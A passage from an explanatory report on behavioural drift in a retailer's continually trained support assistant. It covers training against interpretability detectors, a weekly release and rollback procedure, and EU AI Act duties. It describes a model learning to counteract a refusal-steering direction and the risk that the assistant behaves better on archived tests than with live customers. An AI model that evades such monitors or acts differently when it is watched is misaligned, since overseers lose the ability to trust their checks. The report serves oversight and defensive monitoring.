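Bhalla and colleagues' work on refusals also provides some evidence for the objection. They first steered the model towards refusal while training it on the chosen responses, many of which complied with harmful requests. Afterwards, the same refusal direction had less effect on the model, and a direction recomputed from the trained model was also weaker than normal. The researchers think this kind of steering causes training to favor changes that counteract it. Steering on the rejected responses instead worked better and preserved more of the direction's effect.

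The danger is real, and it depends on how the detector is used in training. The encouraging results come from Goodfire itself, and a single training run is a weaker test than a year of weekly updates against the same detector.

Goodfire also suggests using some interpretability tools for training and different ones for testing. SAEs need little enough compute to guide training, while slower tools such as activation oracles could check the finished model. Goodfire calls such solutions hypothetical and concedes that tools built on the same assumptions might fail together. The retailer's staff can run a simpler, independent test by comparing refunds with the policy, without looking inside the model.

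### A release procedure for the support assistant

The retailer can combine these checks into a weekly routine. It should write down what the update is meant to change and set the thresholds before it sees any results, because a team that wants to release the update will be tempted to excuse a bad result. The thresholds below are only examples.

| Step | Go ahead if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse the week's feedback | No reliable lead shows an unwanted lesson about refunds, refusals or honesty | Correct the data or the reward and repeat the analysis |
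| Train a candidate | Accuracy on routine questions falls by less than 2 points | Weaken the correction and retrain |
| Replay the disputes | The concession rate is at most 2.7% | Hold, then look for the cause |
| Compare the features | No watched feature moves much more than in a control | Investigate |
| Investigate what moved | The engineers find the cause and the change is harmless or planned | Hold |

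For the feedback analysis, the retailer could use the default filters in Bhalla and colleagues' viewer. They show a lead only if it involves at least 25 pairs and a cluster of at least 10 features, and points the same way in both halves of the data. The retailer should also require a z above the corrected threshold of 5.3. An engineer then reads the examples before anyone changes the data.

The retailer trains both the candidate and a control that learns from shuffled ratings. If it uses reward shaping, it should start with the smallest λ that removes the advantage of conceding. To check for side effects, it tests the candidate and last week's checkpoint on routine questions. If the assistant normally gets 90% right, detecting a fall to 88% takes about 3,800 replies per version.

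The 2.7% limit is for a retailer that can tolerate a true concession rate of up to 3%. The retailer replays each of its 1,000 archived disputes ten times, which produces 10,000 replies. With that many replies, a checkpoint with a true rate of 3% would pass only about 4% of the time, and one with a true rate of 2% would almost never fail. In the running example, this rule would probably stop the third or fourth update. The limit stays fixed from week to week, and the retailer also compares each result with the previous week's.

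The retailer watches 50 features chosen in advance. It investigates any feature whose change since last week differs between the candidate and the control by more than 3.3 standard errors, a threshold that would cause two or three false alarms a year. To catch slow changes since the original version, it also uses a CUSUM to add up each feature's weekly excess over the control. If each CUSUM raises a false alarm every 900 weeks, the 50 together will raise one about every 18 weeks.

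The engineers start with the replies in which the feature changed most. They then replay the disputes with the feature suppressed to see whether it affects concessions. Finally, they retrain the model without the suspected examples, and separately without the same number of random ones. They accept the explanation if removing the suspected examples reverses at least half of the change and removing the random ones doesn't.

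If they have no answer by Monday, last week's checkpoint stays in service, and the next update starts from it rather than from the rejected candidate. The retailer loses a week of improvements. After a release, staff should keep auditing live refunds, in case the assistant behaves better in archived disputes than with customers. If the audits show a rate above 3%, the retailer restores the previous checkpoint.

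The full procedure is too much work for a small shop. If it handles 500 disputes a week and the rate of wrongful refunds rises from 2% to 3%, it makes five more wrongful refunds a week, which may cost less than paying an engineer for a morning. The shop could instead rely on payment software, audits and the fixed limit. The full procedure makes more sense for a company with millions of customers, or one whose errors can injure people.

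### Limits and duties from outside

A company that sets its own limits can also loosen them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. A model that moved too far would automatically need a new evaluation.

Choosing how to measure the distance between models is difficult. If a regulator used KL divergence over all conversations, and disputes made up 5% of them, the rise in concessions from 2% to 13% would add only about 0.007. A harmless change in style that adds 0.01 per token would add 2 over a 200-token reply, nearly 300 times as much. A limit strict enough to catch the rise in concessions would therefore block almost every update, so drift bounds would have to cover named behaviours separately.

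The Initiative also proposes detailed logs of what a model learned after release. For the retailer, these would include the feedback, filtering rules, reward weights and the reason for each release. An auditor could use them to trace a fault to a particular update. The Initiative also suggests putting learning and safety in separate parts of a model, and replacing one-time approval with continuous certification. It says that none of these proposals is fully developed. The separation looks especially hard, because safety training shares its weights with everything else. Wilf-Townsend adds that continuous monitoring of individual users' models could threaten those users' privacy.

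It may also be unclear who is liable for drift. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes care that its model doesn't discriminate, a software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually makes it discriminate. The agent caused the change but is the least able to notice it. Responsibility is clearer in the retailer's case because the retailer trains its own assistant.

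Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, companies must develop these systems to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take appropriate measures against any such loops. The same paragraph mentions backup plans as a way to make a system robust, and these could include a stored checkpoint.

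These duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems, but did not change the wording of Article 15(4). According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

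An ordinary refund assistant probably isn't high-risk, but the amendment also lets companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct serious biases. It specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence later inputs. With the required safeguards, the retailer might use this provision to check whether drift had made the assistant stricter with one ethnic group, though the provision doesn't require it to check.

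It is unclear how much drift Article 15(4) covers. It clearly applies to a model that trains on its own biased answers. It applies less clearly if customers would have rewarded the same bad behaviour regardless of the model's earlier answers, because the fault then lies in the reward rather than in a feedback loop. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15's robustness provisions more generally.

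Technical standards could settle some of this, but they are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, and are still developing the rest.

Systems on the market before the new dates get a grace period, which ends when a company makes a significant change to the design. The amendment's recital gives no threshold for "significant" and no rule for adding up small updates, so it does not settle whether drift like the retailer's, which consists entirely of small updates, would end the grace period.
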